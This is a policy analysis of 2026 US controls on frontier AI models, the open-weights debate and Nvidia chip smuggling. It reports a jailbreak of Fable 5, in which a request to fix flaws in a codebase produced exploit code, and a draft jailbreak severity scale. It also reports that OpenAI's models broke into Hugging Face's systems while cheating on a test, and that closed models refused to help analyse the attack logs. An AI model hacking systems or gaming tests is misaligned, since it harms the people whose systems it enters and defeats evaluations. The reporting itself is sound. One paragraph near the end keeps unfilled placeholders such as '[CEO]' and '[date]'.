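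Public evidence of military use is stronger. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found, in a report published by MyJoyOnline, that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI systems for defence. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* likewise finds that Chinese military and public security applications use models built partly from Western outputs. A specialised military model may need only a few thousand examples, so defences designed to detect millions of repetitive requests could slow a company like MiniMax but still miss a small military laboratory.

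## Export controls on models: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the US government's help keeping Chinese developers away from their models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and barred Anthropic from letting any foreigner use its two most advanced models without a licence. Anthropic, which had supported export controls on chips for years, shut off both models for everyone and objected to the order.

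### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers set in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model, and the developer cannot switch it off or see how it is used. Sending a closed model's weights to another country is therefore easy to treat as an export, like sending the blueprints for a machine.

American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If the rules covered Claude's weights, Anthropic would need a licence before a German engineer in its San Francisco office could work with them.

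Most users send a prompt and get text back without ever seeing the model's weights, as when a lawyer in Berlin asks Claude to summarise a contract. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this exchange is an export. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. That treatment has also let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy.

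The government's best reason for treating access to a model as an export is distillation, in which a user trains a competing model on its answers. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though someone with enough patience can work back from it to something like the original source code. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering, and American security agencies say that Chinese companies distil models on an industrial scale.

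### The control that never took effect

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and did not restrict access to models. Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, would have been at five times the threshold, but people abroad could still have used it over the internet.

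In arguing about the rule, Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic focused mainly on chip quotas and data centres. The control on weights threatened their sales less, because a developer could keep the weights at home and sell access to foreign customers.

The rule would also have added model weights to the government's list of controlled items. The Trump administration abandoned the whole rule in May 2025, so when the Commerce Department decided to restrict Anthropic's models 13 months later, it needed a different legal basis.

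### A voluntary framework, then a compulsory licence

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models. Developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order said that this part did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

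A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

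On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for Americans too.

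News reports disagree about whether the letter gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for them. Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters, wrote that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both accounts could be right if the letter named a danger without explaining how the models created it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

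Officials told Anthropic that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed the discovery to researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

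Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code to exploit one of them. If these results are right, Chinese hackers could still do those tasks with other models after Fable 5 went offline. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has not published its own evidence to compare them with.

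### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it applied to foreigners everywhere.

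According to the Harvard essay, the letter cited two provisions. One allows controls on military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries that includes China and Russia, which is a poor basis for blocking civilian users elsewhere, such as a British hospital, from Fable 5. The other lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither establishes that using a model counts as exporting it. The essay concludes that if an answer from Fable 5 is not a release of technology, the department had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States.

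To get around this problem, law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. For example, instructions for making a restricted weapon part could qualify, but a summary of a contract would not. Lutnick's letter did not use this theory, since it restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answers.

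On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing that the law does not treat cloud access as a release. The government lifted the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to settle the question. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How the models returned

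Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing over the order. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The permission also covered the organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

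Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The agreement therefore covers models that the original letter did not mention.

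Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the last, since asking a model to fix flaws in code takes little ingenuity. The scale could help officials explain their actions, but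 they would still have to decide what score justifies a recall.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limit. Altman, who had planned an open launch, called the change "bad news". OpenAI added that it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

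OpenAI did not receive an export control order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the threat of similar treatment makes the government's requests voluntary in name only. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review. The Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank, had reached a similar view in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which says that an order presented as voluntary had created involuntary preapproval.

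The White House disputes this description. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies got early access to new models, while a White House official said that the administration did not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Both statements could be true, since choosing who gets a model first is different from approving its release, but the distinction made little difference to OpenAI's customers in the last days of June.

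### Other companies and foreign customers

Microsoft and Google both sell Claude through their cloud services, and Google also makes its own frontier models, so both have an interest in predictable rules. Their work on the jailbreak scale is consistent with that interest but is not a public position on the order. More than 80 individual cybersecurity executives and specialists, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

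The order also took a defensive tool away from America's allies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss hurt the allies' cyber capabilities. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Companies that want the world to rely on American technology now have to persuade buyers that a government order will not suddenly cut them off.

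Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, pointed out that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A government could defend both decisions if it thought Fable 5 was more dangerous than the chips, but the administration has not made that argument in public.

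### What the government has not published

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August 2026 and discussed it with company executives, but did not release the text. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. People familiar with the framework expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most. Executives said that skipping the government review would be risky, especially if someone found a safety problem after a model's release.

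*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so a ban on sharing could remove a source of independent testing.

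The public also lacks the government's evidence for the June order and the details of the protocols Anthropic accepted. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, but the government had not released it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* contrasts this secrecy with chip controls, which use public measures such as processor speed. It suggests that officials could keep their hacking tests classified and still publish a threshold so that developers know whether to expect a review. The Diffusion Rule would have set such a threshold for model weights, at 10^26 operations.

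### Whether Anthropic contradicts itself

In a statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Amodei proposed such a law the same month.

The order also differed from the chip controls that Anthropic supports. Those controls are strictest for China and other adversaries, whereas Lutnick's letter applied equally to users in London and Beijing. Chip designers can read the thresholds before they design a product, as Nvidia did with the H20, but Anthropic could not have known what to change before releasing Fable 5. The argument for denying a technology to a rival also requires that the rival has no good substitute. Amodei thinks China cannot make enough competitive chips, but Anthropic's tests suggest that a Chinese model could already do what the jailbreak allowed.

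Critics can find a double standard in Anthropic's record. It wanted a ban on the H20 even though Nvidia had designed that chip to fit the published thresholds. It also supported the Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips to friendly countries such as Poland. Its argument that other models have the same abilities resembles one it rejects for chips, the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that China already has enough computing power.

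Anthropic had also supplied much of the case for controlling its models. It had held back an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. It had also accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts, and that accusation makes it easy to imagine Fable 5 being diverted. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". On 30 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Amodei had already made a similar comparison about chip sales to China.

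Anthropic's objection to the order's scope is consistent with its position on chip controls, since even the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland tens of thousands of chips and let its citizens use American models. Its objection to the evidence is also consistent if its tests are accurate. Its objection to the process is harder to reconcile with its support for restricting the H20, unless it would ask for the same public evidence and fair procedure when the government stops a chip sale.

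A chip keeps working for its buyer even if the seller later regrets the sale, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Anthropic can cut off a user's access to a model at any time, which gives officials more room to check the evidence first. But it can restore access within a day, so a mistaken suspension does less lasting damage than a mistaken sale. Amodei applied the first half of this reasoning to rented chips in 2025.

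## The July 2026 letter on open-weight models

A developer cannot shut off an open-weight model that users have already downloaded, the way Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 after the government's June order. In July 2026, parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on open-weight models from China. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

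### What prompted the letter

Earlier that month, the Chinese developer Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the model's success revived efforts that officials had dropped the year before. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, and the White House had considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading Kimi sends nothing to Moonshot, so a listing would probably have worked mainly by scaring customers away.

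By the time the letter appeared, the administration was defending open models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for such copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). An expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations said nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as a category. The signers were therefore arguing against a broader policy than officials were discussing. They did not mention China directly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, so they did not have to defend Moonshot by name.

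### What the signers asked for

The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid early restrictions that would stifle competition or push innovation abroad. The signers also defend distillation as a normal technique. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want targeted legal and commercial measures against them.

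Nvidia's original copy of the letter lists 25 signers, including IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon and AMD. Tom's Hardware observed that none of the first signers sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta was a partial exception because its newest model, Muse Spark, was closed at the time, though the company made its money from advertising.

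### The leadership argument

The signers write that American leadership "will be judged not by one frontier AI model" but by how widely an open ecosystem spreads through the economy. In *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, Chow (2026) describes them as warning that such restrictions could drive more users to Chinese AI.

The reasoning is a version of the dependence argument. Many developers want a model they can run and modify themselves, either to save money or to avoid relying on one supplier. If the best such models are Chinese, these developers will build on Qwen or DeepSeek. They will write software for those models and train new ones from them, and other companies will adopt the same conventions. Chinese developers would then set technical standards for much of the world. Jensen Huang adds that models made for Huawei's chips would help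 Huawei sell those chips abroad.

This is a good reason to publish more American models, but a weaker one for leaving Chinese models unrestricted. A ban on American companies using Kimi would not stop Meta from releasing a competitor, and might even bring Meta customers. It would also have no direct effect on a developer in India. The signers' points about price and choice are stronger arguments against such a ban. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, an AI coding company that signed the letter, as saying Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

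The signers also say open weights keep customers from being locked into a single provider. If so, a company using Qwen is not locked into Alibaba either. The company can keep its copy indefinitely or move to another model, so China gains less leverage than it would by supplying chips or a closed service. Users would still depend on Alibaba for new versions, and retraining a replacement takes work.

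### Meta's changing release policy

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known case for open models in 2024, when Meta was giving away its Llama models. He wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal the weights. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he told investors that there would be a global open-source standard and that it was important for that standard to be American.

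In a July 2025 memo on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Mark Zuckerberg was more cautious than he had been six months earlier. He wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as quoted in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy and reported that the company's shares rose 6%.

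Meta signed the letter in July and returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained on Muse Spark's outputs. In an essay released with the model, Zuckerberg wrote that it was important for the United States and its allies to lead in open-source AI, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much larger model that uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, according to the company's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

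*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta had recently launched Muse Wonder, which is more advanced than Muse Spark Open and which Meta wants to keep proprietary. Fortune (2026) gave a less charitable reading of the August change, suggesting that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Both accounts fit a company that charges for its strongest models, or keeps them for its own products, and gives away those it can no longer sell at a premium.

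### OpenAI's open models

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. They were its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman said he wanted the world to build on an open set of AI tools made in the United States and based on democratic values. OpenAI also wanted to reach smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not afford closed models, and customers that had to keep data on their own machines. Altman had conceded in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's breakthrough, that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

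Two days after releasing its open models, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was stronger. Like Meta, it kept its best models closed. No American rule required either company to do this, and even the abandoned Diffusion Rule exempted open weights. The shortage of strong American open models in mid-2026 therefore resulted mostly from companies' own decisions. The signers ask the government not to make the shortage worse, but none of them promises in the letter to release a frontier model.

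### Who builds on Chinese models

The clearest usage figures for 2026 come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Its three most popular models in October, measured by the amount of text they processed, were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The ranking probably overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch models often, while many large customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company.

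Named businesses give a better idea of what the models are used for:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Moonshot's Kimi.
- DoorDash, a delivery company, sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi.
- Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it "substantially retrained".

Even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

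Downloads are split more evenly. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American ones about 16%. Llama had reached 1.2 billion downloads by early 2026, according to crypto.news, but that total reflects Meta's early start and doesn't show how many people still use Llama. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times, while a company that downloads it once can serve millions of customers.

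These figures support the first half of the leadership argument, that developers will build on Chinese models when they are cheap and good enough. The evidence that this gives China control is weaker. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through American service providers, and Thomson Reuters runs Qwen on its own infrastructure. Alibaba doesn't need to handle the data in either case, and American companies can be paid for the computing. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, says risks remain even under such arrangements. He and another committee chairman have opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI.

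American developers now offer more alternatives, including Nemotron from Nvidia and Beam from the start-up Reflection AI. Muse Spark Open came out in mid-October, so it is too early to tell from that month's ranking whether the model will win customers back.

The administration has not restricted Chinese open models. In November 2026 it was considering a rule that would make companies that use these models, such as Airbnb, disclose it on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing.

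### Weights that nobody can recall

Dario Amodei responded to the letter on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that harmless ones were a public good. But he thinks powerful open models may be riskier than closed ones, because developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release.

The safeguards on open-weight models are also easier to remove. Someone running a downloaded model can leave off separate classifiers like Fable 5's. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, a user can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Muse Spark Open can run on a high-end Apple desktop computer, so someone misusing it may not need a data centre that others could monitor.

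An open release also reaches every rival at once. Chinese developers can download Muse Spark Open as easily as American ones, and can collect its outputs for distillation without opening false accounts. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model for military use. Zuckerberg's reply, that China could steal the weights anyway, is strongest for poorly secured models. It also depends on a thief gaining as much as anyone would from a free download, but theft takes time and may fail.

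The signers concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue in response that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that more people can find and fix flaws in open models.

In the same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed commercial models refused for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The case shows that defenders can need open models and that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. It leaves open whether defenders would have the advantage if every attacker had a model as good as OpenAI's.

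Amodei doubts that they would, especially in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. In software, defenders can send out a fix in days. For now, Kimi K3 seems less dangerous than its general ability suggests, since British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models.

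Instead of a ban, Amodei repeats his calls for chip controls and action against distillation, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop a foreign army or a terrorist from using them.

The same test could still affect open models much more than closed ones. Suppose a closed model and an open model can both design a dangerous virus, but the closed one has a classifier that blocks such requests. The closed model might pass, while the open one would fail if testers assumed users would remove its safeguards. Mandatory testing could therefore keep the strongest open models off the market without banning open models as a category. Amodei says tests should determine how risky open models are, and mentions research on training methods that might make them safer.

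### What each side earns

Open models take customers from companies that sell closed ones, but they can either reduce or increase chip sales. For example, a task might cost $10 on a closed model, including $4 for chips, and $2 on an open model, including $1 for chips. A customer who switches and still runs only one task would spend $3 less on chips. A customer who keeps spending $10 could run five tasks and would spend $5 on chips, $1 more than before. Nvidia gains if lower prices lead people to use much more AI.

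Nvidia also gains a wider range of customers. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia's chips, and that users of open models could become its main customers over time. Nvidia's agreement in November to buy Hugging Face gave it a further interest in the success of open models. Microsoft and Amazon can rent out computing power whichever model a customer runs, though both also earn money from closed models. Amazon signed even though it is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

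Meta can afford to give models away because its advertising business pays for them. That business brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land, which also points out that Zuckerberg's August essay never mentions advertising. Free models also put pressure on the prices Meta's competitors charge.

Sales are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's signature, since a ban on Chinese models would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies may offer. OpenAI had just had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Signing also committed the company to very little, because the letter does not ask closed developers to open their models.

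David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies had brought the administration ideas for a ban every three to five months, but did not name the companies. Amodei publicly opposes a ban, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly. The measures he does support would still hold back Moonshot and DeepSeek.

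## Chip smuggling, Megaspeed and who must trace the chips

Chips are hard for chipmakers to control once they have shipped. American export rules rely on sellers to know who is buying their chips and where the chips will go. Nvidia long maintained that its advanced chips were not reaching China illegally, but on 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that they were. Much of the questioning was about one Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power.

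### From denial to admission

When Anthropic defended the Diffusion Rule in April 2025, it mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy belly and others who had packed graphics processors with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should concentrate on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy electronics. Both stories came from real customs seizures, but they involved only about 200 ordinary computer processors and 70 graphics cards, so they were weak evidence about data-centre chips. Nvidia's reply did not address the better evidence, such as the shell companies Anthropic also described.

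In May 2025, Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). He pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. That weight is an obstacle to someone carrying chips by hand, but a company with plausible paperwork can send the system by ordinary air freight.

At least one smuggling scheme was under way in the months before Huang spoke. A Texas businessman and his company later pleaded guilty to smuggling, and the US Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Huang may not have known about this case, but he told senators that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen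 Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

At the December hearing, Huang said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026) reports that he described a complicated supply chain in which "there are sources of leakages". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of misleading investors and the public. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he replied, "It was not a lie," and added that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

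Huang could have believed what he said in May 2025, since an investigation is not proof. But saying there was "no evidence of any" diversion went much further than saying he trusted one customer, and Nvidia stopped selling to that customer a month later.

### How Megaspeed got its chips

About three weeks after the October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' purchases abroad, a holding company owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly created Singapore company. She is a Chinese citizen who became a senior Megaspeed executive, and is not related to Jensen Huang. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after the transfer. McGuire, who takes these details from the New York Times, writes that Megaspeed then had no customers and no experience running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets.

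Megaspeed nevertheless won a large commitment from Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singapore company. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, cites internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware covered by the controls on China, including transactions with an Alibaba subsidiary. That is about 400 times Megaspeed's assets at the end of 2023.

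Megaspeed would have broken the law if it sent servers on to China without a licence. Supplying Megaspeed itself without a licence would also have broken the rules if its ultimate parent was in China. But before November 2026, most companies understood the rules to allow renting computing power to Alibaba from a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, so having Alibaba as a customer does not show that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

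Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment in its data centres during inspections, according to Mollman.

Chips reportedly kept arriving through other companies. McGuire thinks one source may have been Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which is on the Entity List. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. The controls don't stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, so Aivres could buy them there without a licence. It could then ship servers to Megaspeed, which appeared to be a Singaporean customer. Nvidia's list would have stopped its own sales to Megaspeed, but not resales by other buyers.

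### What investigators have and have not shown

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Open Magazine's *US Vows Legal Action Against Megaspeed in Chip Probe* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the two departments promised criminal action if investigators established violations. Nvidia chips have been smuggled, but Megaspeed's involvement is still an allegation.

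| Claim | Evidence so far | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China | Guilty pleas; Huang's testimony | Huang says Nvidia sold to no one it believed was diverting chips |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | A US investigation and press reports | Megaspeed denies it |
| Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company | Its change of owner, thin finances and Alibaba's early commitment | Megaspeed says it follows export rules |
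| Megaspeed got chips after June 2025 | Press reports; Aivres is a possible source | Huang says Nvidia is still investigating |
| Alice Huang passed information to Beijing | The New York Times' account of what US intelligence agencies believe | China's embassy calls the allegations smears |

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that American and Malaysian officials and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of violations. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the claims of diversion the year before. That is hard to reconcile with Huang's account of the inspections, in which Megaspeed seemed unwilling to show Nvidia everything, because a partial inspection cannot account for the chips it didn't cover.

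Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. If Megaspeed misled its suppliers, Nvidia may have been deceived, though that would not explain why it certified such an inexperienced company so quickly. Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that the reports about its business are "not supported by verifiable evidence". It has hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026).

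[CEO] has acknowledged an affair with [executive], who worked at a customer under investigation. The relationship bears on export compliance because he had not disclosed it. He told House members that he had sometimes left his phones and computers with her, though he had no reason to think anyone had tampered with them. In his written testimony, [testimony citation], he says he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. [News citation] reports that he resigned on [date], but [company] had reinstated him by the time of the Senate hearing.

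### How many chips smugglers have moved

McGuire considers the number of diverted chips the most important question for the hearings, and Huang did not answer it. Public estimates come from court cases, journalists' investigations and statistical modelling. The Washington think tank CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because its researchers had to rely on indirect evidence such as reported deals. A month later, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled in three months.

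The table converts dollar amounts to chips by assuming that each chip, including its share of a server, costs $50,000. Actual prices vary with the chip model and the smuggler's markup.

| Source of the figure | Period | Amount | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas guilty pleas | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | 3,200 |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 20,000 |
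| Charges against a Supermicro co-founder and two others | – | $2.5 billion | 50,000 |
| CNAS | 2024 | – | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Megaspeed's contracts | – | $13.3 billion | Up to 266,000, not necessarily in China |

The figures can't be added together because some may count the same chips and the Supermicro charges are still allegations. Megaspeed's total is a poor measure of smuggling because a contract doesn't prove delivery, the records may include both the purchase and the resale of the same hardware, and many of the chips may still be in Southeast Asia.

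At the Financial Times' rate, smugglers would move about 80,000 chips a year, the same order of magnitude as the CNAS median of 140,000. If each of those 140,000 chips were as powerful as an H100, one year of smuggling would have added about 14% to the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. That is a substantial addition, but 140,000 chips is far fewer than the millions that Dario Amodei considers decisive.

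Amodei also argued in 2025 that smugglers would struggle to hide $10 billion of trade. Megaspeed's contracts exceed that, and American officials did notice the company, as he would have predicted. But that was not enough, since they were still investigating two years later.

Nvidia has argued that smuggled chips are a poor basis for data centres because it won't service them. The lack of service probably raises costs for smugglers' customers, but Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips. Chinese institutions also keep buying Nvidia chips, including universities blacklisted by the United States, as Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

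### How a chip could prove where it is

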